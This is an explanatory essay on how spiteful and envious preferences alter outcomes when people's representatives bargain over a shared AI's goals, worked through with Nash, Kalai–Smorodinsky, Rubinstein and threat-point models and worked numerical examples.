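# Spite and envy in bargaining over what a shared AI should value

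## What is negotiated, and what spite and envy are

Some proposals for very powerful AI would take the system's goals from a large number of people instead of from its builders. People disagree about what the future should contain, so any such proposal needs a rule for combining their wishes into one set of goals. In one family of rules, each person gets a representative, the representatives bargain, and the AI pursues whatever they agree on. Software would simulate the bargaining by modeling what each person wants and computing the deal.

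Economists have modelled bargaining mathematically since about 1950, usually assuming that each party cares only about its own share. Real people sometimes care about other people's shares too, including out of spite or envy. A spiteful person counts someone else's loss as a gain, and an envious person minds having less than others. Both preferences can change which deal the negotiators reach.

### Why bargain over an AI's goals

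Most of this discussion goes back to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to everyone. The AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be, to the extent that those wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later outline on the reference site Arbital, lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding.

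The case for including everybody is partly about fairness and partly about avoiding a fight. Alice may want an AI built around her own values, but she can give Carol and Dennis little reason to prefer her values to Bob's. All of them might accept a procedure that extrapolates everyone's values, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it. A commenter on the Arbital article disagrees, arguing that equal weight for each living person is only one of many defensible weightings and would sharply cut the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

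Majority voting and adding up utilities are simpler than bargaining, but both can go wrong. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines a united 51% who think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49%. An AI that obeyed the majority would hurt them, however little the 51% cared. Adding up everyone's utility (a number for how much a person wants each outcome) requires putting different people on one scale, and Cederborg shows that several published ways of doing so would let one person with an extreme enough utility function outweigh billions. Yudkowsky never meant CEV to be a majority vote. In his original account, a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

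For weighing strong wishes against weak ones, Arbital points to a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) designed for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain for one another's support, then vote, and she acts on the result. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) describes the procedure in more detail. Delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or join in a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has some reason to bargain with a small minority.

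In the version applied to CEV, which Cederborg (2023) describes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, billions of delegates negotiate over what the AI will do, each representing one person's extrapolated values. Its appeal is that people who care intensely about one issue can concentrate their influence on it. In Arbital's example, a small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from the cruelty.

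That reassurance depends on what the other people want. It would be strange for someone to put credence in a moral theory that requires harming another theory she finds plausible. But when the bargaining is among billions of people rather than among theories, some are certain to want others hurt, as Cederborg points out.

CEV has always been a long-term goal, and Arbital advises against it for anyone's first advanced AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that people's extrapolated wishes would converge. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that an AI following CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of the deception, and prefers fixed requirements of honesty and lawfulness. But simulated bargaining already exists on a small scale. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes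 instructions for a language model to list everyone with a stake in a situation and the possible actions, simulate the negotiation, and treat its conclusion as the moral answer.

### What a bargaining problem is

The standard formulation of a bargaining problem comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two parties can both gain by cooperating, and they can cooperate in more than one way. Each possible deal gives each party some utility, and so does the outcome if they fail to cooperate, which economists call the disagreement point, or fallback. A deal is a Pareto improvement on the fallback if, by the parties' own standards, it makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Typically many deals pass this test, and the problem is to say which one rational parties would choose.

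Suppose Ada and Ben share an AI that can spend 100 units of resources on their separate projects. Each values only the units that go to his or her own project. If they cannot agree, the AI stays off and both get nothing. An even split is then a Pareto improvement, and so is 70–30, and so even is 100–0, since the loser does no worse than with the AI off. The Nash bargaining solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two gains over the fallback:

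$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are Ada's and Ben's utilities from the deal, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their utilities from the fallback. If Ada gets $x$ units, the product is $x(100 - x)$, which is largest at $x = 50$.

If only the fallback changes, so that without a deal Ada gets 20 units and Ben still gets none, the product becomes $(x - 20)(100 - x)$, which is largest at $x = 60$. Ada keeps her 20, and they split the remaining 80 equally. She gets 10 more units than before, although neither the AI's abilities nor anyone's wishes have changed.

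Nash derived the product from a few conditions: the parties never settle on a deal when another would be better for both; if their positions are symmetrical, they do equally well; and removing options they would not have chosen does not change the deal. Changing the units of either person's utility does not change it either, so the solution does not require comparing Ada's satisfaction with Ben's. In Nash's own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. That would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56, so the solution gives Jack the ball.

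*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents two alternatives to Nash's solution: the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have gained, and the egalitarian solution, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible. All three measure gains from the fallback. According to the paper, AI designers have to specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit.

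When a union and an employer negotiate, the fallback is what would actually happen without a deal, perhaps a strike. An imaginary negotiation has no actual fallback, so one has to be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) faced this problem when they applied Nash's solution to moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, and they concluded that one has to select a fallback that gives sensible results. Their candidates include the worst available outcome for each party, doing nothing, and the random-dictator baseline, under which each party has some chance of deciding everything alone. They also allow parties to have unequal weights by raising each party's gain to the power of its weight. With one delegate per person, the weights are equal and the formula above needs only one more factor for each additional person.

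In both examples the parties care only about what they themselves receive, but the mathematics does not require this. Nash's utility functions apply to what happens to both people, so Ben's utility can fall as Ada's share rises. If he enjoys her loss, his enjoyment enters the product as a gain like any other. But if Ben is envious, Ada affects his well-being merely by doing well, which violates Nash's simplifying assumption that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

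### Spite, envy and their relatives

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, meaning that it wants to frustrate them as an end in itself. Generalised spite is aimed at other agents as such, vengefulness at agents who seem to have done wrong, and group-specific spite at the members of a particular group. The paper comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and its main concern is AI systems that might acquire such motives in training. The definition fits people equally well, and an appendix applies it to them.

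Ordinary language has several neighbouring words, and the differences between them affect what a delegate would ask for:

- Spite is a preference that is better satisfied when someone else is worse off. Ben would have the AI leave a valley empty sooner than let Ada live there, although he has no use for it.
- Envy is a dislike of someone else having more than oneself, and it stops once one is no longer behind. Ben wants the AI to shrink Ada's estate to the size of his own, after which he loses interest.
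- Sadism is a desire for suffering itself. Ben wants the AI to keep Ada in pain, and quietly confiscating her property would do nothing for him.
- Malice is a standing ill will towards someone's well-being. Ben asks the AI to make Ada's life go badly and does not mind how.
- Revenge as an end in itself is the wish to see a wrongdoer suffer whether or not any good comes of it. Ada once cheated Ben, and he wants the AI to punish her even though she can never cheat anyone again and nobody else will hear of it.

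"Hostile preferences" is a convenient name for the whole group. The economist John Harsanyi called most of them "antisocial preferences".

Spite and envy are the easiest to confuse, but their utility functions differ. Let $x$ be Ben's share and $y$ Ada's. In the simplest version, a spiteful Ben has utility $x - sy$ and an envious Ben has utility $x - e\max(y - x, 0)$, where the positive numbers $s$ and $e$ measure the strength of his spite and envy. If Ben has 40 units and Ada has 60, either Ben would be pleased to see her lose a few. If Ben has 60 and Ada has 40, the envy term is zero, so only the spiteful Ben would still like her to have less.

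Malice also differs from indifference. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue others' well-being or to fail to value it. Only the first is a hostile preference. Someone who merely fails to value others' well-being can still do terrible damage with a powerful AI, such as flattening a village for a slightly better view. But he would accept a small payment to leave the village alone, and he wouldn't give up anything just to see it destroyed.

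### Tactics, conditions and competition

People can act with hostility without having hostile preferences. Ben might threaten to have the AI wreck Ada's projects because he hopes she will offer him a bigger share. If he would rather not carry out the threat, it is a tactic. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky limits his worry about hostile participants to those who want the harm "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic". Cederborg likewise describes his imagined fanatics, who believe that heretics deserve to suffer, as "non strategic". The difference is sharper in idealised bargaining, because Nash assumes that each party fully knows the other's preferences. Ada can therefore see through a bluff, unless Ben can bind himself in advance to carry out the threat. If he really wants to hurt her, there is no bluff to see through. A rough test of whether he does is whether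 he would secretly give something up to make her worse off, with no further negotiations to come.

An agent can want harm for its own sake even if that desire developed because it was useful. Macé and colleagues suggest that spite may develop because others give way to an agent they believe will accept heavy costs in a conflict. Revenge is the hardest case, since punishment also deters. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, another document from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor warns that any test for excessive punitiveness has to separate it from useful deterrence and the enforcement of norms. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, according to which people choosing a punishment attend more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another. That suggests a good deal of human vengefulness is more than a tactic, whatever it evolved for.

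Hostility can also depend on circumstances. A person with unconditional spite wants others to do badly regardless of who they are or what they have done. Macé and colleagues consider such spite rare in humans when it is strong enough to cause great harm. They call the desire to punish perceived wrongdoers ubiquitous, and they think hostility to outsiders is more widespread than general spite and has played a large part in genocides. An estimate of how many delegates would arrive with hostile instructions therefore depends heavily on whether it includes people whose hostility is conditional. Most of these people would be harmless in a negotiation where the condition did not hold. But with billions of people represented, nearly everyone belongs to some group that somebody hates, or has done something that somebody considers unforgivable. Many of these conditions also rest on beliefs about who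 did what to whom, which extrapolation could change.

Ordinary competition can look like hostility. When Ada and Ben divide 100 units, every unit for her is one fewer for him, so each will argue for the other to get less, even if neither cares how the other fares. If Ben is then offered another 50 units from somewhere else, he will have no objection to Ada keeping hers if he is only a competitor, but if he is spiteful he will take the extra units and still object. Observers can easily misjudge which motive Ben has, and so can the parties themselves. Macé and colleagues mention the "fixed-pie error", the tendency of negotiators to overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other side's loss. A delegate who knew more would not make that mistake, and some apparent enemies would turn out to want different things, as Bill and Jack did with the pen and the book.

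## How spite and envy change a two-party split

Ada and Ben again have 100 units of a shared AI's effort to divide, and both get nothing if the talks fail. Ada cares only about her own share. If Ben likewise cared only about his own, the Nash solution would give them 50 units each. If he also cares how much Ada gets, the split depends a great deal on whether he is spiteful or envious.

### Spite on one side

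As before, a spiteful Ben has the utility $x - sy$, where $x$ is his share, $y$ is Ada's and $s$ is the weight of his spite. At $s = 0.5$, each unit that goes to Ada bothers him as much as losing half a unit of his own. If the talks fail, both shares are zero and so is his utility, so he refuses any split that would put him below zero. Ada and Ben will divide all 100 units, because any leftover could go to Ben at no cost to Ada. That makes $y = 100 - x$, and Ben accepts only if $x - s(100 - x) \ge 0$, which rearranges to

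$$x \ge \frac{100s}{1+s}$$

If Ben were selfish, he would accept any share above zero. He needs at least 33.3 units at $s = 0.5$, 50 at $s = 1$, and 75 at $s = 3$.

To find the Nash split, multiply Ada's gain by Ben's:

$$(100 - x)\bigl(x - s(100 - x)\bigr)$$

This product is zero when Ben gets everything, and zero again when he gets his lowest acceptable share. It is a quadratic, so its peak lies halfway between those two points:

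$$x = \frac{1}{2}\left(100 + \frac{100s}{1+s}\right) = \frac{50(1+2s)}{1+s}$$

At $s = 0.5$, Ben gets 66.7 units and Ada gets 33.3. Ben gets 16.7 units more than he would if he were indifferent to her.

Ben's displeasure at Ada's 33.3 units lowers his utility by half that amount, or 16.7, and his extra 16.7 units exactly offset it. His utility is $66.7 - 16.7 = 50$, the same as a selfish Ben would get from an even split. For every value of $s$, Ben ends up with a utility of 50 and Ada gets $50/(1+s)$ units, so the whole loss from his spite falls on her. At $s = 1$ she gets 25 units, and at $s = 9$ she gets 5. She will still sign, since 5 units are better than none.

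Spite moves the split exactly as a good fallback would, although Ben has no such fallback. A selfish Ben who could get 33.3 units without a deal would also finish with 66.7. Bolle and Otto, in *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, use the same linear utility function and call the lowest acceptable share a "psychological outside option". They too find that a spiteful player receives more than a selfish one under Nash bargaining.

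### Spite on both sides

Now let Ada be spiteful as well, with weight $s_A$, and write Ben's weight as $s_B$. Ada will accept a deal only if $y \ge s_A x$, and Ben only if $x \ge s_B y$. Putting Ada's condition into Ben's gives $x \ge s_A s_B x$. If Ben is to get anything at all, this requires

$$s_A s_B \le 1$$

When the product of the two weights is greater than 1, no division satisfies both parties. If Ada's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 3, she needs 33.3 units and he needs 75, a total of 108.3 when only 100 are available. A more capable AI would not help, because with 1,000 units to divide they would need 333 and 750. Leaving some of the effort unused would not help either. Tossing a coin for all of it also fails, since with linear utilities a gamble is worth the same as its average. When the product is exactly 1, one ratio of shares is acceptable to both, but it leaves neither better off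 than with no deal.

Below that limit there is a range of acceptable splits, and the Nash solution is the midpoint. If both weights are 0.5, Ben's share can be anywhere from 33.3 to 66.7, and the midpoint is 50. Two selfish people would split evenly too, but each would have a utility of 50 instead of 25. At weights of 0.9 the split is still even, and each person's utility falls to 5.

In units of effort, then, Ada could win back everything she lost to Ben's spite by becoming equally spiteful. Bolle and Otto suggest that people do something like this without planning it. They hypothesize that bargainers adopt whatever preferences benefit them in their role, and that in two-person bargaining these are spiteful ones. The risk of losing the deal limits how much spite is useful. A population that had learned to bargain this way would show more spite in bargaining than elsewhere in life, and it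 would be hard to say whether that spite was a tactic or a preference.

In *The role of envy in ultimatum games*, Kirchsteiger (1994) calls the preference envy, but his formula is the one used here for spite. He assumes that both weights are below 1, so an even split leaves both people better off than no deal, and agreement is always possible. This assumption is stricter than necessary. If Ben's weight is 3 and Ada's is 0.25, they can still reach a deal, because he needs 75 of the 100 units and she needs only 20.

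Kirchsteiger thinks ignorance is a more plausible cause of failed bargains than extreme hostility. If Ada thinks Ben's weight is 0.3 when it is really 0.5, she may make a single final offer of 23.1 units, which he will reject. This kind of failure disappears when each side fully knows the other's preferences, as Nash assumed. A simulation that modelled Ada and Ben accurately would also remove it, but would not prevent the failure that occurs when the product of their weights is greater than 1.

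The two parties' weights may also depend on each other. In the model that Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* fits to laboratory data, the weight a player puts on an opponent's income depends partly on the player's belief about the opponent's weight. If hostility provokes hostility, two people who could each have reached a deal with a selfish stranger might be unable to reach one with each other.

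### Envy and the even split

The usual formula for envy comes from a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. Kohler and Schlag (2017), in *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, apply it to two bargainers. In the notation used here, Ben's utility is

$$u_B = x - \alpha\max(y - x,\, 0) - \beta\max(x - y,\, 0)$$

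When $\beta$ is zero, this is the envious Ben of the previous section, with $\alpha$ in place of $e$. The term with $\beta$ is usually called guilt, and it applies only when he has more than she does. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$, which means people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

When Ben has less than half, the gap is $100 - 2x$, and he accepts only if $x - \alpha(100 - 2x) \ge 0$. His lowest acceptable share is therefore

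$$x = \frac{100\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

The smallest share Ben will accept is 25 units at $\alpha = 0.5$, 33.3 at $\alpha = 1$ and 44.4 at $\alpha = 4$. It never exceeds 50, however large $\alpha$ is, because Ben has nothing to envy at an even split. Two envious people can therefore always agree on half each, and there is no limit on their weights like the one on the product of two spiteful people's weights.

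Envy doesn't change the Nash split, which stays at 50 for every value of $\alpha$. Suppose Ben has less than half and Ada gives him one more unit. She loses 1, and he gains $1 + 2\alpha$, because he gets the unit and the gap between them narrows by two. The product of their gains rises, so the Nash solution shifts effort to Ben until their shares are equal. Once Ben's share $x$ exceeds 50, the envy term is zero and the product is $x(100 - x)$, which falls as $x$ increases. Adding some guilt doesn't change the split either.

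This result does not depend on the straight lines in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, Birkeland and Tungodden (2013) use a smooth curve, in which a person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the share they get and the share they consider fair. They prove that if both people consider half fair, the Nash solution is half each, however much they care about fairness.

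But the result holds only if two selfish people would have split evenly anyway. In the previous section, Ada could get 20 units without a deal, and the Nash solution gave her 60 and Ben 40. If Ben is envious with $\alpha = 0.5$, he minds her being ahead in the deal and also minds her 20 units in the fallback. Together these move the split to 50–50, so his envy gains him 10 units. More envy would not take him past 50.

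What Ben compares his share with also matters. In Fehr and Schmidt's model he compares it with Ada's, but people often compare theirs with what they think they are owed. Birkeland and Tungodden describe two executives dividing a bonus, one of whom produced more while the other's output sold at a higher price. Suppose the first thinks 80% is a fair share because of the work, and the second thinks 75% is fair because of the revenue. At a weight on fairness that Birkeland and Tungodden consider realistic, the two will accept no less than 54% and 50%. These add up to more than 100%, so there is no deal, even though neither wishes the other any harm. A negotiator whose sense of fairness favours her can leave the other party as badly off as a spiteful one can. Birkeland and Tungodden also show that when the Nash solution gives someone less than she thinks is fair, she gets more from it if she cares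 more about fairness.

### When Ada's gains cannot go to Ben

In all these examples, a unit that Ada gives up can go to Ben. But a shared AI might be able to do far more for her project than for his, and a finished project may be no use to anyone else. Suppose Ada and Ben each already have results worth 50 units, which they keep if there is no deal. A new plan would bring Ada up to 150 and Ben up to 60. A selfish Ben would agree, since he gains 10.

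An envious Ben with $\alpha = 0.5$ would not. Under the plan his utility is $60 - 0.5 \times 90 = 15$, well below the 50 he has now. With Ada at 150 he would need a share of at least 83.3, which comes from solving

$$x - 0.5(150 - x) \ge 50$$

If the AI can't raise Ben above 60, the only way to get him to agree is to limit what Ada gets. He will accept 60 as long as she gets no more than 80. Within that range, the Nash solution gives her 65. That is 85 less than under the original plan, and none of the difference goes to Ben.

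Nobody has wasted anything here in the Pareto sense, because Ben counts each of those 85 units as a loss to himself. If the benefits were transferable, the solution would split the 210 units equally, 105 each, and Ben's envy would again make no difference. So envy is harmless when benefits are transferable but can do great harm when they aren't. Spite does harm in both cases. A spiteful Ben with $s = 0.5$ would want 100 units before he let Ada have her 150.

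### Offers and counter-offers

The Nash solution is a formula for the result of bargaining and doesn't model the offers that lead to it. Since the early 1990s, economists have also put hostile preferences into models that specify who makes offers and when. In *A Comparative Model of Bargaining*, Bolton (1991) proposed that people bargain over both cash and "relative" money, the disparity between their payoffs. Most later work starts from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two people take turns proposing a split. Each refusal delays agreement by a round, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a factor $\delta$ below 1. Selfish people with the same $\delta$ agree at once, and the first proposer gets $100/(1+\delta)$ units. At $\delta = 0.9$, Ada gets 52.6 if she goes first, and Ben gets 47.4.

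*Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining* (Kohler, 2012) solves this game for envious players. The players still agree immediately, and each player's share rises with their own envy. If a selfish Ada goes first and Ben is envious with $\alpha = 0.5$, Kohler's formula gives Ben 49.6 units, about 2 more than a selfish Ben would get. As equally patient players approach perfect patience, the split approaches 50–50 however envious they are, matching the Nash solution.

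Mild guilt weakens a player's position, because being ahead in a later round is worth less to someone who would feel bad about it. Kohler and Schlag show that when both players feel the same mild guilt and very little envy, the first speaker can get more than a selfish person would. At $\delta = 0.9$, with guilt $\beta = 0.4$ and no envy, the first speaker gets 54.2 units. When $\beta$ is above 0.5, the players split equally because neither wants to be ahead.

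Kohler and Schlag's method works for spite as well. Let $f(v)$ be Ben's utility when Ada's is $v$. If Ada speaks first, their general result is that she gets the $v$ that solves $f(v) = \delta f(\delta v)$. For a spiteful Ben, $f(v) = 100 - (1+s)v$, and the solution is

$$v = \frac{100}{(1+s)(1+\delta)}$$

At $s = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, Ada gets 35.1 units and Ben gets 64.9. As $\delta$ approaches 1, her share falls to $50/(1+s)$, the Nash figure. Patience therefore removes the advantage of envy but not the advantage of spite. *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, which lets people's attitudes depend on how they feel the other side is treating them, similarly finds that a player's share falls as the opponent's spite rises.

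Ben might also enjoy deadlock itself. In *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game* (Guha 2016), a malicious player gets a fixed bonus in every round in which the other player has received nothing. If Ben's bonus is worth 5 units a round and $\delta$ is 0.9, a selfish Ada who makes the first offer gets 26.3 units and Ben gets 73.7. The model works only while the bonus is below 10 units a round, because at 10 the discounted value of refusing forever equals that of getting all 100 units, and Ben has no reason to settle. This limit shrinks towards zero as the players become more patient, so even slight malice can prevent a deal between very patient people.

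That is nearly the reverse of the result under linear spite, where patience leads to a stable 66.7. The results differ because the linear model counts failed talks as a single outcome that Ben values at zero, while Guha's players keep enjoying each other's deprivation for as long as it lasts. Guha's assumption seems closer to the truth if a failed negotiation means the AI stays off and Ada's project never gets built.

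Other models differ on how easily hostile players reach agreement. Kohler's envious players and Guha's malicious ones settle in the first round, but Leroch (2015), in *Rubinstein Bargaining with Other-Regarding Preferences*, finds that players who put a negative value on each other's payoffs take longer to agree and reach less equal outcomes. They are also more likely to harm each other if they can.

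Ben's advantage also depends on Ada having nobody else to deal with. Montero, in *Altruism, Spite and Competition in Bargaining Games*, studies players who compete for partners, with proposers chosen at random. In this setting, the most altruistic player can do best if players are fairly patient, and with perfect patience neither altruism nor spite affects anyone's material share. Ada could look for a partner who doesn't resent her in an open market, but she has to deal with Ben if the negotiation needs everyone's consent.

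### How much depends on the formulas

The table gives Ben's share of the 100 units under several rules, assuming that Ada is selfish and that both get zero if they don't agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are the two alternatives to Nash's solution from the previous section. When Ben is envious, he dislikes getting less than Ada but feels no guilt about getting more.

| Rule | Selfish Ben | Envious Ben ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Spiteful Ben ($s = 0.5$) |
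|---|---|---|---|
| Ada makes one final offer | 0 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Alternating offers, Ada first, $\delta = 0.9$ | 47.4 | 49.6 | 64.9 |
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 | 57.1 | 66.7 |
| Egalitarian | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben makes one final offer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Spite helps Ben under every rule except the last, where he could already take everything. He gains less from it under the egalitarian solution than under Nash's, but the egalitarian solution requires measuring Ada's and Ben's satisfaction on a common scale, and a different scale would change the figure of 60.

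The finding that envy leaves an even split unchanged is more fragile, and it fails under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Ben's envy cuts Ada's maximum from 100 units to 75, because he would refuse anything under 25, while his own maximum stays at 100. The solution gives each of them the same fraction of their own maximum, here four-sevenths, so Ben gets 57.1 units. A designer who chose this solution over Nash's for an unrelated reason would also reward envy.

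Kirchsteiger shows that a responder whose utility falls as the other person's payoff rises will insist on a positive share, whatever the exact shape of the utility function. But the midpoint formula, the limit on $s_A s_B$ and the claim that a bigger total changes nothing all depend on spite being linear. Kirchsteiger doubts the last claim. Someone offered 1 dollar out of 10 may well refuse out of resentment, but few people would refuse 1 million dollars out of 10 million. He therefore works out a version in which the weight of spite shrinks as a person's own income grows. The experiments available to him showed only a very slight effect of the size of the total, but the sums were always small.

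If he is right, a very capable AI would make spiteful people easier to bargain with, because there would be much more to share. If Ben's weight dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, he would accept as little as 20% of the total instead of a third, and his Nash share would fall from 66.7% to 60%. Two people who could not agree because their weights multiplied to more than 1 might become able to. This works only for someone whose resentment fades as he gets richer. If Ben wants Ada in particular to have nothing, more resources for the AI also mean more that she could have, and the smallest share he would accept may not fall.

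## Threats and the fallback when talks fail

So far Ada and Ben couldn't change what happens if they fail to agree. The AI stays off, and each keeps whatever they already had. Real negotiators, such as a union and an employer, can usually change this fallback, and they do so to get a better deal.

Suppose Ada and Ben each have earlier work that does not depend on the shared AI. The present value of that work counts as zero, so a negative number means damage. If the talks fail, Ben can sabotage Ada's work, but doing so also damages his own, leaving her at −60 and him at −20. Ada cannot retaliate. If they agree, they still have 100 units of the AI's effort to divide.

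### Choosing a threat

Nash's 1950 solution takes the fallback as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise his model as a two-stage game. First, each player independently chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine the fallback, or disagreement point. Then the players get the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point. Each player therefore chooses the threat that gets them the best deal given the other's threat, even if they would not want to carry it out.

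The result is simple when the players can pay each other in something like money. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain, only the difference between the two fallback payoffs then matters. For a selfish Ben and a total of 100 units, his share is

$$x = \frac{100}{2} + \frac{d_B - d_A}{2}$$

If talks fail, Ben's threatened sabotage would leave him with $-20$ and Ada with $-60$. The difference is $-20 - (-60) = 40$, so Ben gets 70 units in the bargain instead of 50. He gains from any threat that would hurt Ada more than him.

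Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which the first player can either cooperate or wreck everything. If she cooperates and the second player then does what is best for himself, she gets 1 and he gets 5. If she wrecks everything, both get nothing. Without bargaining she would cooperate, since 1 is better than 0. Under Nash's solution they get 3 each, so he gives her 2 to refrain from something she had no wish to do. Her share also depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt her. It drops to 2.5 when Kohlberg and Neyman change the example so that the destructive move can leave her at −1.

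Game theorists normally ignore a threat like hers because it isn't credible. It counts in Nash's model because the players have to carry out the threats they chose. Without that requirement, a selfish Ben loses his extra 20 units and the split returns to 50–50. If the talks failed, he would choose 0 over −20, and Ada knows this because she knows his preferences.

### A threat Ben would enjoy carrying out

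Now give Ben the spite of the previous section, with $s = 0.5$. Sabotage still costs him 20 units, but Ada's loss of 60 is worth 30 to him:

$$-20 - 0.5 \times (-60) = +10$$

He would sooner sabotage her work than walk away, so he has no need to bind himself to anything. The fallback is now −60 for Ada and +10 for Ben, and the product of their gains is

$$(160 - x)(1.5x - 60)$$

This is zero at $x = 160$ and at $x = 40$, so it peaks at $x = 100$. Ben gets all the AI's effort. Ada signs anyway, because the deal saves her from 60 units of damage.

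With a harmless fallback, the same spite gained Ben only 16.7 units, and a selfish Ben who could commit to the threat gained 20. A spiteful Ben with the same threat gains 50, well over the combined 36.7. The sabotage weakens Ada's position whoever carries it out, but it improves Ben's own fallback only if he is spiteful.

The size of the effect can change abruptly. Ben loses a third as much from sabotage as Ada does, so he will carry it out only if his $s$ is above one third. His Nash share is 62.5 units just below that threshold and 92.5 just above it. If a system had to estimate people's preferences, a tiny error in measuring spite near the threshold could move 30 units from one person to the other. The threshold depends on how much Ben loses relative to Ada. If he could wreck her work without losing anything himself, even slight ill will would make his threat credible.

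If Ada is equally spiteful and can do the same to Ben, their threats cancel out and the deal returns to 50–50. But if the talks failed, both would now carry out the sabotage, and each would end up at −80 instead of zero. If their spite weights are both 2, no deal is possible. The AI stays off and they also wreck each other's work, and both prefer this to sharing.

### Risking a fight

Ada gives in to Ben because she knows exactly what he will do. Macé and colleagues are more concerned with parties who are unsure how the other will bargain, and who must weigh the chance of a better deal against the risk of a destructive conflict. They argue that a spiteful agent minds conflict less, because some of the destruction falls on its opponent, and enjoys winning more, because the opponent ends up with less.

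Suppose Ada has offered an even split and Ben is thinking of demanding everything. If she gives in, he gets all 100 units. If she refuses, they fight and each loses 20. A selfish Ben values the even split at 50, victory at 100 and the fight at −20, so the demand is worth the risk if he thinks she is at least 58% likely to give in. A spiteful Ben who subtracts half of Ada's payoff from his own ($s = 0.5$) values the same outcomes at 25, 100 and −10, so a 32% chance is enough.

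Macé and colleagues add that spite does not by definition raise the expected harm from conflict. One reason is that Ada may respond to Ben's spite by giving in nearly every time, in which case they could fight less often than if he were selfish. For that to happen, she has to know that he is spiteful and be able to give him what he demands. The greatest danger seems to come from hostility that the other side has underestimated, as with Kirchsteiger's rejected offers in the previous section.

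### Real, feigned and adopted spite

People who would accept losses to hurt an opponent can get better terms. Macé and colleagues call spite a commitment device for this reason. The advantage may help spite spread, but only if others can recognise it.

A taste for punishment can also spread among people who know nothing about one another. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) studies the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The players act rationally on their preferences, but evolution changes those preferences over time. Huck and Oechssler prove that a preference for punishing unfair offers succeeds in small groups even when interaction is anonymous. Nearly everyone ends up splitting equally, but Huck and Oechssler don't attribute this to true fairness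 or altruism.

Simple arithmetic suggests why group size matters. Someone who turns down 10 units out of 100 loses 10 and makes the proposer lose 90. In a group of five, that lowers the average of the other four by 22.5, so the person who refused moves ahead of them. In a group of 100, the others' average falls by less than 1, and the refusal is almost pure loss. If evolution rewards doing better than one's neighbours, it favours spite in the small group but not in the large one. Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds* reports on another evolutionary model of the game, by Forber and Smead, that also connects fair offers with spite.

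A quicker option for someone preparing for a particular negotiation is to pretend. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes bargainers who interpret each other's behaviour and choose their own with its effect on expectations in mind. In a model by Abreu and Pearce, two players bargain over many rounds, and their actions towards each other before they agree affect their payoffs. There is a small chance that either is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy whatever the consequences. An ordinary player can do well by imitating one of these types. The best imitation is to demand the share that Nash's threat model would give, accept nothing less, and carry out the threat in every round until the other side concedes. As the chance of meeting a truly stubborn type approaches zero, this strategy still guarantees the imitator almost that share. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A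 Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, later strengthened the justification for Nash's solution and argued that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in his original two-stage game.

In Ada and Ben's case, a selfish Ben could use this strategy to get close to 70 units even if he cannot bind himself. A truly spiteful Ben would get 100, because his preferences make the sabotage easier for him to keep up than for an impostor. A selfish Ben therefore gains from pretending to be spiteful, though he would gain more from becoming so.

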